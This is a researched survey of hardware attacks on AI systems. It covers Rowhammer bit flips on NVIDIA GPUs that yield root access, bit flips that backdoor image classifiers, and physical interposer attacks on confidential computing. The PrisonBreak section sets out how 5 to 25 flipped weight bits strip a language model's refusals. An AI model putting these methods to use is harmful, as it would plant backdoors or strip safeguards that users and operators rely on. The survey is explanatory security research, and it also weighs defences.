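The attacker in this test shared the card with the victim, which some cloud systems allow by letting users take turns. Data can stay in the card's memory between turns. The attacker released the memory containing a vulnerable cell, and the victim's program then received it because the programs used a memory manager that immediately reuses whatever a program frees. The attacker could not choose which weight would land on the cell, so the researchers shifted the victim's memory at random up to 50 times per network and reported the worst result. With one of the two useful flips, eight attempts were enough on average to reduce a network's accuracy by more than 99%.

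The researchers reported the problem to NVIDIA in January 2025, and later to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. NVIDIA confirmed it and published a security notice in July that recommended turning on error correction (ECC). That was sound advice at the time, because all eight flips were single-bit errors that ECC would have corrected. But ECC slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10% and took up about 6% of the memory, so not everyone uses it.

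### Attacks on the card's page tables

Changing a weight harms one network, but in 2026 three teams attacked the card's page tables, which determine what memory each program on the card can access. These tables work much like the ones Seaborn and Dullien attacked on PCs, although the driver keeps them in the card's own memory. Each entry also has a field that determines whether its address is on the card or in the computer's main memory, so an attacker who controls a page table on the card can try to use the card to change main memory.

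If the IOMMU is off, the card can access all of main memory, including the kernel's data. When on, the IOMMU limits the card to the areas that the graphics driver has opened to it.

GDDRHammer and GeForge, two of the three attacks, took over the host when the IOMMU was off, which is a common default on Ubuntu according to *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). In GDDRHammer, researchers from the University of North Carolina and Georgia Tech hammered the rows on both sides of a victim row and flipped about 95 bits per bank on an A6000, compared with two for GPUHammer. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* gives a higher figure for GDDRHammer, 129. GeForge flipped only about two bits per bank, but that was enough because an attacker needs just one suitable flip in a page table.

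Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that the GDDRHammer team also found the RTX 3060, a consumer card, vulnerable and said turning on the IOMMU could help. GPUBreach, the third attack, took over the host even with the IOMMU on.

### GPUBreach: from one flipped bit to the whole machine

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, started with an ordinary user's program on an A6000 with ECC off. They needed a flip that changes the page number in a page-table entry by enough to move it to a different 2 MB block of memory. Of 34 flips in six banks, nine were suitable. The attack then has four steps:

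1. The program makes the driver put a page table on the vulnerable cell. The driver normally keeps page tables away from users' data, but when their area is full, it takes another block from the memory that users share. The program fills the area and makes sure that the vulnerable block is free at the right moment. It can tell from a delay when the driver creates a new block of tables.
2. The program hammers a nearby row, which it owns. The flip changes the page number in one entry, so one of the program's addresses now leads somewhere else. With the flip that the researchers used, the new location was 16 MB away.
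3. The program checks whether the new location is one of its own pages. It can recognize them because it wrote a different number in each one beforehand. If the page isn't its own, the program rearranges its data and tries again. About 44% of attempts succeeded.
4. The program gives up this page and makes the driver put another page table there. One of the program's ordinary addresses now leads directly to a page table. By writing page numbers into that table, the program can read and change all the memory on the card.

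These steps took 17 seconds on average. Finding a suitable flip beforehand took much longer, about three hours of searching for each one.

Lin and colleagues then used this access to steal private keys from a program that used cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Each key stayed on the card for only about 0.6 ms, so the attacker had to work out in advance which pages to watch and copy them at the right moment. The attack succeeded in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges. They also copied the weights of a large language model from a running server, which is easier to time because the weights stay in memory as long as the server runs.

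In another test, removing a single branch instruction from cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that does much of the arithmetic in neural networks, reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. Their running time changed by less than 7%. Checking the weights for tampering would not have revealed the attack, because the weights had not changed. Finding the right instruction among more than 5,000 took less than two hours, and the attacker can do this search on another machine.

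The last step was to get from the card to the host. Even with the IOMMU on, the card can write to the buffers in main memory that it uses to exchange messages with its driver. The driver runs in the kernel and is written on the assumption that only trusted parts of the card write to these buffers. The researchers found dozens of places where the driver used values from the buffers without checking them.

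In the exploited case, a number in a message determines how many entries the driver copies into a fixed-size buffer. If the attacker makes this number too large, the driver writes past the end of the buffer and overwrites some of its own pointers. The attacker can then make the driver write four bytes anywhere in kernel memory, which is enough to change the record of a program's user rights and become root. The attacker also has to know where to write, and the paper assumes they can learn this through other known attacks.

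The IOMMU kept the card within its permitted memory throughout this attack, but missing checks in the driver let the attacker into the kernel. NVIDIA can add these checks in a software update, which would block this route to root access without replacing memory chips. The attacker would still control everything on the card, including other users' models and keys.

The researchers told NVIDIA about GPUBreach in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice. Google paid the researchers a $600 bounty. They mention no reply from Amazon or Microsoft. They had also seen two cloud providers rent out workstation cards with ECC off by default, months after NVIDIA recommended turning it on.

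### GPUThor: enough flips to defeat ECC

Earlier attacks on graphics cards hammered all rows at about the same rate, so most of their activations went to decoy rows. Uneven patterns like Blacksmith's are harder to produce on a graphics card because it combines repeated requests for the same row to save time. A program that requests a row three times may cause only one activation.

GPUThor measured when the card combines requests and found a way to keep them separate. It also found that the chips' TRR circuits appear to repair rows only about once in 72 refresh intervals, whereas the same team's earlier work had assumed a repair in every interval. This gave an attacker more freedom to arrange the accesses and made it possible to activate an aggressor row up to 110,000 times per refresh window, 6.6 times as often as with GPUHammer.

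Lin and colleagues compared the number of flips with those in earlier papers:

| Attack | Flips per GB on the A6000, with ECC off | What has to be off | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUHammer | 16 | ECC | Neural networks lose almost all accuracy |
| GeForge | 18 | ECC and IOMMU | Root on the host |
| GPUBreach | 45 | ECC | All of the card's memory, then root on the host |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | ECC and IOMMU | Root on the host |
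| GPUThor | 114,488 | Nothing, if three bits flip in one word; IOMMU, if two do | Root on the host |

Bits also flipped on three other Ampere workstation cards, the A4000, A4500 and A5000. The A5000 was the most vulnerable, with about 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with up to 550,000 for Blacksmith on DDR4. With ECC off, preparing and carrying out a GPUBreach attack on the A6000 took 22 hours with the old hammering method and about one minute with the new one.

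The number of flips matters because an attack can get past ECC only if several flips hit the same word. The researchers concluded from the pattern of errors that NVIDIA's ECC protects each 16-byte word separately. Like the usual ECC in servers, it can treat a three-bit error in a word as a single-bit error.

On the A5000, the researchers found 94,389 flips in four banks with ECC off. Those banks hold 256 MB, or about 16.8 million words of 16 bytes. If N flips fall independently among W words, the expected numbers of words with two and three flips are roughly

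N² ÷ 2W = 94,389² ÷ (2 × 16.8 million) ≈ 265

N³ ÷ 6W² = 94,389³ ÷ (6 × 16.8 million²) ≈ 0.5

The researchers found 306 double flips and two triple flips. Chance alone accounts for most of the double flips. Some excess over chance is unsurprising because the flips were not spread evenly across memory banks. The weakest bank had 31,797 flips, about a third more than the average.

The formulas also show why ECC had seemed sufficient. GPUHammer's method produced 658 flips on the same card, and at that count the expected number of double flips is only 0.013. GPUThor produced 143 times as many flips, which makes the expected number of double flips about 20,000 times higher and that of triple flips almost three million times higher.

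The figures of 306 and two are predictions of what would get past ECC, because the researchers rented the A5000 and could not switch ECC on. They tested ECC only on their own A6000, where hammering four banks caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, about one per hour. Each error stopped every program on the card until someone reset the card, so an attacker could keep a shared card out of service for much of the day. After the ninth such error in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card reported itself as defective. The researchers note that a dishonest owner could use this to get a free replacement.

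After corruption is detected, the card takes about 10 ms to stop running programs, and during that time a program can still use a corrupted page-table entry. With the IOMMU off, the attacker needed less than 1 ms to become root and kept root access after the card had stopped. With the IOMMU on, the longer GPUBreach method could not finish within 10 ms.

That method required an error that the card doesn't detect. On the A6000, the researchers found a word in which three bits flipped together. ECC mistook this for a single-bit error and flipped a fourth bit to correct it, and the program kept running. The researchers used this error to gain root access with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

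This attack is much harder than GPUThor without ECC. Locating the right bits took about four days, because triggering an uncorrectable error too early would make the card replace the row with a spare. The researchers also assumed that the attacker had sole use of the card. One usable triple flip on one card is weak evidence of how many other A6000s have one. On the evidence so far, ECC still makes a takeover slower and less certain, especially when combined with the IOMMU, but it no longer rules one out.

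As on servers, the count of corrected errors can reveal an attack in progress. But ordinary users of the card can see this count too, so an attacker can use it to find vulnerable cells. The count also largely stops increasing after a few thousand errors.

### NVIDIA's response in 2026

The researchers reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and also informed Google, Microsoft and Amazon. At NVIDIA's request, they kept it secret until 25 August. According to TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l’attacco che aggira l’ECC delle GPU NVIDIA*, NVIDIA published a new notice on 21 August that recommended using ECC together with isolation. This advice is more cautious than recommending ECC alone, but it does not fix the memory or the TRR circuits.

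TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reported that in early September GPUThor still had no patch and no entry in CVE, the public list of security flaws. The researchers plan to release their code on 15 November, after which others will be able to try the attack without repeating months of measurements.

NVIDIA could make attacks harder by changing the driver. Lin and colleagues suggest in GPUBreach that the driver keep page tables permanently apart from users' data, so that users no longer own the rows next to them, and check everything it reads from the card. Stronger error correction could handle more bit flips per word, but would use more memory and could slow the card further. Future cards could also have per-row activation counters.

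### Who is at risk, and whether HBM is vulnerable

Every attack in the Toronto papers requires the attacker to run code on the card. The code needs no special rights, but someone who can only visit a web service or send prompts to a model cannot run it. ilSoftware.it's *GPU NVIDIA sotto attacco* also makes this point and describes the risk as greatest on workstations, servers and cloud services where people who don't fully trust each other share a card. Root access to the host is especially useful to an attacker in a cloud that separates customers only by containers, because containers on a host share its kernel.

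All the cards with confirmed bit flips are workstation or consumer models. Many laboratories and cloud companies use them for AI, but the largest AI systems mostly run on data-centre cards with HBM. GPUBreach reported no known demonstration of a Rowhammer attack on cards with HBM2 or HBM3.

GPUHammer failed to flip bits on an A100, which has HBM2e memory. GPUThor failed on an A30, which has HBM2, and on several newer GDDR6 cards, such as the L4 and L40. Lin and colleagues argue only that the A100's ECC would also miss a triple flip, and nobody has yet shown that an attacker can cause one there. TecnoAndroid's claim that the technique remains workable on the A100 therefore goes beyond the evidence.

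Data-centre cards have other protections. From the A100 onwards, they can often confine an uncorrectable error to the affected program, which makes it harder to disable a card for everyone. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature can also divide a card's memory so that different customers' data never share a bank. GPUHammer predicts that this would prevent one customer from corrupting another's data but does not test it, and GPUBreach lists the feature's effect on its own attack as unknown.

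Other researchers have used Rowhammer to flip bits in HBM2 chips on a test board with about 20,000 activations, which GPUThor's hammering rate on GDDR6 could easily reach. The attacks on the A100 and A30 may therefore have failed only because these cards' TRR circuits stopped the patterns the researchers tried, as TRR at first did on DDR4.

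## Changing an AI model by flipping bits in its weights

GPUHammer's damage was easy to notice because the image classifiers it hit stopped recognizing almost anything. Other researchers have chosen which bits to flip more carefully, so that the altered network otherwise keeps working normally. Some altered image classifiers give a wrong answer when an image contains a certain pattern, and some altered chatbots answer requests they should refuse.

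Operators of AI models normally assume that their weights, once loaded into memory, stay the same unless someone with permission to write there changes them. File permissions and the separation between programs are supposed to enforce this, but Rowhammer bypasses both.

### How one bit can outweigh millions

Besides its five exponent bits, a 16-bit floating-point weight has one bit for the sign and ten for the mantissa, a fraction between 0 and 1. For ordinary values,

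value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + mantissa).

The number 0.5 has an exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary, and a mantissa of 0. The effect of a flip depends on its position:

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest mantissa bit | About 0.5005 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 changes its stored exponent from 01110 (14) to 11110 (30), so the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. An attacker would have to flip the lowest mantissa bit in about 67 million weights of 0.5 to produce the same total change. Most weights are smaller than 2, so their highest exponent bit is 0, and the attacker needs a memory cell that flips from 0 to 1.

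Many networks are instead quantized, meaning that they store each weight as an 8-bit integer between −128 and 127, which the program multiplies by a scale factor. Flipping the top bit can turn 5 into −123, but no flip can push a weight outside the range, so quantized networks tolerate random flips much better.

### DeepHammer: a few flips reduce a network to guessing

*DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) showed that quantized networks were vulnerable too. In a small image classifier, 100 random flips reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The researchers then searched for the combinations of bits that would do the most damage, considering only bits they could flip in the machine's memory. After between 2 and 24 of these flips, image and speech recognition networks of 12 different designs did no better than guessing.

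The attack made these flips in real memory within minutes. It had to be precise, because extra flips partly undid the damage. The attacker's program had no special rights and could read the weight file but not write to it.

### Backdoors from one or a few flips

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. Attackers usually plant backdoors during training, but they can also add one to a trained model by flipping bits in its weights.

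*ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two early backdoor attacks needed 84 and 12 bit flips in a small classifier, and that neither considered which bits can be flipped in a memory chip. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) describes software simulations of such attacks as often unrealistic and reports the first backdoor injected on actual hardware.

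*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, an attack that needs to flip only one bit in a network with 32-bit floating-point weights. In the paper's example, the flip changes one weight in the last layer from 0.75 to 1.5. On a normal image, the network multiplies this weight by a small number such as 0.1, so the change hardly matters. The researchers design the trigger to raise that number to about 10, which makes the product about 15, large enough to decide the network's answer.

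The attack needs both the trigger and the bit flip. On a set of small photographs in ten categories, the trigger alone produced the attacker's answer 14% of the time and the flip alone 10%, the rate expected from guessing. Together they produced it 99.96% of the time. Across four sets of images, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on average and lowered accuracy on normal images by only 0.06 percentage points. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an average success rate of 98.9% with one flip in quantized networks.

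Li and colleagues flipped bits in real DDR3 and DDR4 memory, using Blacksmith's method. They found 22,918 vulnerable cells on two machines, and these cells remained vulnerable after a restart. But their published code changes the weights only in software, which they consider sufficient to validate their results. The success rates are for a network in which exactly one bit has flipped.

Hammering real memory often flips bits other than the target. Roy and colleagues tested OneFlip on three DDR4 modules, one each from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. It worked well against ResNet-20, a small classifier, on the SK Hynix module, which had the fewest vulnerable cells. On the Samsung module, the trigger worked only 66.7% of the time, and accuracy on normal inputs fell from about 90% to 64.2%. An operator would probably notice that drop. These tests may understate how well OneFlip works, because Roy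 and colleagues fixed the trigger's size and position, while OneFlip normally designs the trigger around the chosen weight.

In their own attack, ROBBIN, the attacker first records every bit in the memory module that flips under sustained hammering, then arranges the model's data in memory so that all these flips together create the backdoor. On all three modules, the trigger worked about 90% of the time and normal accuracy stayed above 83%, compared with 90% to 94% before the attack. The attacker had to hammer at most 130 memory pages.

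These results come from real memory but cover only two fairly small networks. Roy and colleagues report 97.7% success on a larger network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, but their statement about real hardware does not cover that test.

ROBBIN's success rate also depends heavily on its trigger. Without any flips, the trigger already worked on ResNet-20 in 62% of cases when the network was quantized and 49% when it was not. On the Micron module, the flips raised these rates to 95% and 90%. OneFlip is better evidence of how much a flip can add, because its trigger is much weaker. ROBBIN is better evidence that an attacker can build a backdoor from the flips that a module really produces.

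### PrisonBreak: removing a language model's refusals

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. In *PrisonBreak*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) removed most of these refusals by flipping 5 to 25 bits. They tested ten public models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on 159 harmful requests, and the altered models complied with 80% to 98% of them. One version of Llama 2 complied with 1.3% of the requests before the change and 86.8% after it. Scores on ordinary tasks fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points, so users might not notice anything wrong.

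Larger models were not consistently harder to break. Models that had received more safety training needed a few more flips.

All of these results assume that the attacker can flip any bit. For a test in real memory, the researchers used GPUHammer's hammering methods on an RTX A6000 graphics card with error correction (ECC) turned off. They found only ten vulnerable cells in eight memory banks, and just two were useful. Both could flip a weight's highest exponent bit from 0 to 1.

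The attack needed to change about 20 weights, so the researchers reused the same two vulnerable cells. When the card was short of memory, its software moved an idle model to the computer's main memory and later brought it back. Each time the model returned, the attacker arranged for a different weight to land on a vulnerable cell. Five models then complied with 69% to 91% of the harmful requests, and their scores on ordinary tasks fell by an average of 3.3 percentage points.

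This is good evidence that an attacker can make precise changes even with very few vulnerable cells, though the attack relied on memory swapping and on the same memory manager as GPUHammer. GPUThor has since flipped thousands of times as many bits on the same kind of card, which would give an attacker more bits to choose from.

The motive for this attack is less clear, because an attacker who has a model's weights can remove its refusals on their own computer without Rowhammer. PrisonBreak is more useful for making someone else's chatbot give harmful answers to its users, or for attacking a private model that its owner developed from a public one.

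Coalson and colleagues tested the second case in software by finding bits in one model and flipping the same bits in a related one. Flipping bits found in an earlier training stage of Tulu 3 made the finished model comply with 70% of requests. Flipping bits found in Vicuna made the related Llama 2 comply with 49%. In two less closely matched pairs, the rate was below 20%.

Others have extended this work to attacks that aim for specific outputs. *TFL* (2026) limits its attack to at most 50 bit flips in a language model, and reports about 5.5 million flippable bits in the test machine's memory. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes itself as the first study of such attacks on agents, which use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks.

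### What the attacker must know and share

In all four main attacks, the attacker runs an ordinary program on the victim's machine and has no administrator rights. The other requirements differ somewhat:

| Attack | Must know | Must share or be able to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepHammer | The weights, which memory rows are neighbours and which cells flip | Main memory; read the file of weights |
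| OneFlip | The weights, some sample inputs and which cells flip | Main memory; send the model images with the trigger |
| PrisonBreak | The weights, or those of a close relative, and which cells on the card flip | A graphics card that users take turns on, with ECC off and memory swapping on |
| ROBBIN | The weights and a map of all flips in that particular module | Main memory, for long enough to map it; send images with the trigger |

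An attacker can easily get the weights if the victim runs a public model. If the model is private, the attacker might first have to steal them, as in the GPUBreach attack, which took weights from a shared GPU. Researchers are also trying to make these attacks work without full knowledge of the model. In *Tossing in the Dark*, Wang, Tang and colleagues inject a backdoor with only partial knowledge, and *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) addresses attackers who don't know the weights.

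Learning the memory layout takes more work, and the attacker has to do some of it on the victim's hardware, because vulnerable cells differ even between memory modules of the same product model.

### Does such an attacker have easier options?

SecurityWeek's article *OneFlip* quotes the OneFlip paper as concluding that "the practical risk remains low", because many companies keep their models confidential and an attacker may struggle to get onto the same machine as the model. Qiang Zeng, who led the research, told SecurityWeek that the risk is high if the attacker has moderate resources. He pointed out that large companies publish many models and that cloud customers share hardware.

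Both views can be right, depending on the victim. A small firm that runs a public model on a shared server may meet both conditions, while a company that runs an unpublished model on its own machines meets neither.

Even then, an attacker who knows the weights might prefer to mislead the model through its inputs alone, which is often possible without access to the machine. Li and colleagues compared OneFlip with a single image pattern designed to fool an unmodified network, and the pattern worked in 29% to 56% of cases. Coalson and colleagues found that PrisonBreak made models comply 1.73 times as often as a well-known method that adds specially designed text to the request. Flips are more effective in these tests, but many attackers would accept a lower success rate to avoid having to get onto the victim's machine.

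An attacker who can write to the stored model doesn't need Rowhammer either. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. A compromised account or storage system could give an attacker this access, and the backdoor survives a restart.

Attackers can also change weights in memory more directly. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports that the security company Eclypsium changed weights in less than a minute on an NVIDIA platform, through a processor that helps run data centres. An attacker can also go through a server's management controller. The attacker needs network access to one of these chips, and the operator must have disabled certain protections. On a graphics card with ECC off, an attacker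 could use GPUBreach to rewrite any weight without finding a vulnerable memory cell for it.

Bit flips mainly help an attacker because they leave the stored model file unchanged. Microsoft's researchers say that reliably detecting an edited model requires comparing it with the original weights. If the attacker has flipped bits only in memory, comparing the stored file with the original will show no difference, and reloading the file for inspection will produce an unaltered copy.

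Reloading removes the backdoor as well, so the attacker has to repeat the attack after every restart. Li and colleagues note that a flip near the end of training is an exception, because the program saves the altered weight with the finished model.

Bit flips are therefore useful to an attacker who can run a program on the same machine as the model but can't write to the model's file, and who needs only a temporary change. Fewer attackers fit this description than headlines suggest, but they include other customers on a shared server, whom the operating system is supposed to keep from accessing the model.

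### Integrity checks and their cost

Operators can check a model file by calculating its hash, a short value that changes if any bit in the file changes. To detect flips in memory, they would also have to check the loaded weights while the model runs. Researchers have proposed such checks since at least 2021, but Coalson and colleagues write that many defences of this kind either target different attacks or need too much computation for large language models.

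The slowdown from checking the weights depends on how often the checks run. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 GB, so a card that reads 700 GB per second needs at least 20 ms to read all of it, plus any extra time to calculate the hash. One check a minute would take about 0.03% of the card's time. But the card also has to read nearly all the weights to produce each word or word fragment of an answer, so a full check before every one would roughly halve its speed for a single user.

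Checking the weights once a minute might interrupt an attack like PrisonBreak, which changes about 20 weights one after another, but a backdoor that needs only a single bit flip could cause harm before the next check.

Checking only for implausible values takes less computation. Before the model generated each answer, Coalson and colleagues reset any weight that had moved outside its layer's original range. This reduced compliance with harmful requests from 87.2% to 9.6%, about the same as in unaltered models. When the attacker chose flips that kept every weight within its layer's original range, compliance rose to 70.2%. Both results assume that any bit can flip. On the real A6000, this defence might work better because the only two useful cells changed the highest exponent bit, which made weights enormous.

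Operators can also try to prevent the flips. ECC would probably have corrected PrisonBreak's flips on the A6000, but it would have reduced speed and usable memory by the amounts GPUHammer measured. Roy and colleagues suggest testing the memory first and keeping weights off vulnerable pages. On the Micron module, this restored normal accuracy and reduced ROBBIN's success to what the trigger achieved alone. However, between 7.1% and 60.9% of the pages in their three modules were vulnerable, so the memory lost ranges from modest to prohibitive. Excluding only the worst pages would save memory, but an attacker could try the vulnerable pages that remain. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) proposes a defence for language models that requires no retraining.

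An integrity check that covers only the weights would also miss changes to the code that uses them, as in GPUBreach's attack on cuBLAS. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) attacked the machine code of compiled networks and needed an average of 1.4 flips in real DDR4 memory. Some vulnerable bits were the same in programs with the same structure but different weights, so an attacker may not need to know the weights. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* describes how a single flip in a code library used by common AI software degrades the results of whichever model is running.

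## Physical access and insiders in the threat models of AI systems

Attackers who flip bits in a model's weights usually share a machine with it. The company that owns the machine has far more access, since its staff control the operating system and can open the case. Confidential computing is supposed to let customers run AI models on the machine without trusting that company. It combines a trusted execution environment with attestation, which lets customers check remotely that the protection is on.

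In 2025 researchers defeated this protection with cheap devices that sit between a server's processor and its memory. Two of the three attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, only read the traffic, so they aren't fault attacks. But they test the same assumption that few attackers can get at the hardware.

### What NVIDIA, Intel and AMD promise

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the H100. It requires a processor that can protect a whole virtual machine, using a technology such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor cannot access. The virtual machine and the GPU then agree on further keys to encrypt the data they exchange over PCIe, the connection between them. Before sending any data, the customer checks one signed report about the virtual machine and another about the GPU, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing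 Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists protection against "basic physical attacks" among NVIDIA's goals, which it defines as ensuring that interposers (devices inserted into a connection) on PCIe and the main memory bus "cannot leak data or code". It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) gave the same goal and exclusions.

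NVIDIA can keep the PCIe half of this promise itself. Its encryption mixes a counter into every message, so the same data looks different each time, and a recorded message fails if someone sends it again. For data in the server's main memory, the white paper relies on "facilities provided by the CPU vendors". Intel and AMD don't claim to stop interposers there:

| Company | Physical attacks it says it covers | Physical attacks it excludes |
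| --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA | Interposers on PCIe and main memory | "Sophisticated" attacks |
| Intel | Not stated in its reply to TEE.fail | Interposers on main memory |
| AMD | Reading memory chips after the machine has stopped | Interposers on main memory while the virtual machine runs |

A customer who reads only NVIDIA's paper would therefore expect protection that neither processor maker offers.

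The GPU's own memory, by contrast, holds model weights unencrypted, according to *CloakLM* (2026), because the GPU reads them constantly and decrypting them each time would slow it too much. The hardware restricts which software can read them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) treats probing this memory as out of scope. That is reasonable because the memory is inside the same package as the GPU, under dense wiring and protective layers, and anyone who opens the package is likely to destroy the chip. GPUBreach copied weights from a GPU using only software, but that GPU was an older workstation card that lacks this mode.

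When eight Hopper GPUs work for one virtual machine, the direct connection between them is more exposed than the other connections because its data is unencrypted, as Nertney and Mandakolathur acknowledge. The newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt this data.

### AI services that rely on it

Companies that use these products have sometimes promised more than the chip makers do, and *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) collects examples. Meta, which uses SEV-SNP to protect AI features in WhatsApp, said the technology protects against the infrastructure's owner and "anyone else with physical access to the hardware". NVIDIA made a similar claim. Anthropic, in a post about possibly using such environments for chat sessions, wrote that they include "protections against physical attacks".

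Meta told Goodin that WhatsApp has extra protections that would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the underlying AMD environment. Goodin notes that some of the companies describe the limits more accurately elsewhere, so a careful customer could have found them.

### Why the memory encryption leaks

All three attacks exploit deterministic encryption. Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt each 16-byte block of memory using a secret key and the block's address. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted block is identical both times. Someone watching the bus can't read the value but can tell when it is written there again, and can build a dictionary of encrypted blocks whose contents they know.

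Intel's original SGX for PCs did not have this weakness. It changed the encryption on every write and checked that nobody had replaced memory with an older copy, which was practical because SGX protected only a few hundred megabytes. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write in *TEE.fail* that Intel gave up these protections when it moved to servers so that it could encrypt up to a terabyte. A terabyte contains about 69 billion blocks of 16 bytes, which software reads in any order. To keep these protections, the processor would need to store and protect a separate counter for each block or group of blocks.

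An interposer gives an attacker roughly the abilities of the adversary in Intel's 2015 analysis of SGX. Intel's early documents supported its refusal to address VoltPillager, but Intel once defended against this kind of attack on the memory bus and now excludes it from the threat model.

Chuang and colleagues say server processors no longer detect replayed memory, but even specialists can miss this change. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, published in August 2026, describes the hardware as detecting replayed memory.

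### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

| Attack | Memory | Equipment | What the attacker gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Custom interposer, under €50 | Protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Interposer made from second-hand electronics | The key that signs SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Interposer and old logic analyser, under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

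Battering RAM, from KU Leuven, is the only one that interferes with memory. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same physical location, so the attacker can reach protected data through the second address. Intel and AMD had added checks for such duplicates after an earlier attack by the same group. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) explains that Battering RAM evades the startup check because the interposer can create the duplicates later.

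WireTap recovered a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Its researchers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, then extended the method to DDR5 memory and called the result TEE.fail.

TEE.fail required control of the operating system as well as a tap on the memory wires. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX or TDX, which gives 16 DDR5 channels, and the researchers' equipment could monitor only one. They worked out which addresses use which channel, then modified the operating system's kernel to put the target data on the monitored channel. They also had to repeatedly flush the cache and pause the protected code at the right moments.

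The researchers mainly targeted Intel's own enclave for certifying attestation keys. It signs with ECDSA, which needs a fresh random number k for every signature. To calculate with k quickly, the code splits it into groups of bits and uses each group to look up an entry in a table. If each group has four bits, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit k takes 64 lookups. The researchers recorded what each entry looked like when encrypted, then watched which one the code fetched each time to learn k.

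One signature is then enough to find the private key d. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s, which satisfy

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod q,

where h is a hash of the signed message and q is a public constant. Anyone who knows k can rearrange this to

d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod q.

The machine was fully updated, and Intel's attestation service gave it the highest trust rating. The attack takes three minutes according to Goodin, and about 15 according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Either would be short enough for a maintenance visit. Goodin reports that one version of the equipment fits in a briefcase and that the attacker has to connect it only once.

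On AMD's newest server processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL running inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had recently added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it does not hide traffic on the memory bus.

### Borrowing another GPU's attestation

An attacker who has Intel's key can sign a report that an ordinary virtual machine is a protected one. A customer who rents a confidential GPU also expects a report from NVIDIA. The researchers did not extract NVIDIA's key, but they didn't need it, because NVIDIA's report proves that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode somewhere without tying that GPU to a particular virtual machine. The attacker can request a report from a GPU in another computer and pass it on to the customer.

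Chuang and colleagues tested this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running software in protected virtual machines. One application hosted programming notebooks, and the other was a chat interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection. The researchers used their own copies of the systems, so no real users were affected. The operator could have read every conversation in the attack on the chat interface.

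The same technique would presumably work against a developer who sends encrypted model weights to a cloud and releases the decryption key only to machines that pass attestation, though the researchers did not report testing this. Before TEE.fail, Gu and colleagues had identified that the GPU's protection depends on the protected virtual machine, which holds all the sensitive data before it reaches the GPU and has the rights to configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine has therefore effectively broken the GPU's protection too.

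### The vendors' replies

Intel responded in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research "does not change" its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. It lists the then-current Xeon 6 among the affected processors. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it "does not plan to provide mitigations", because it also considers such attacks out of scope. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs.

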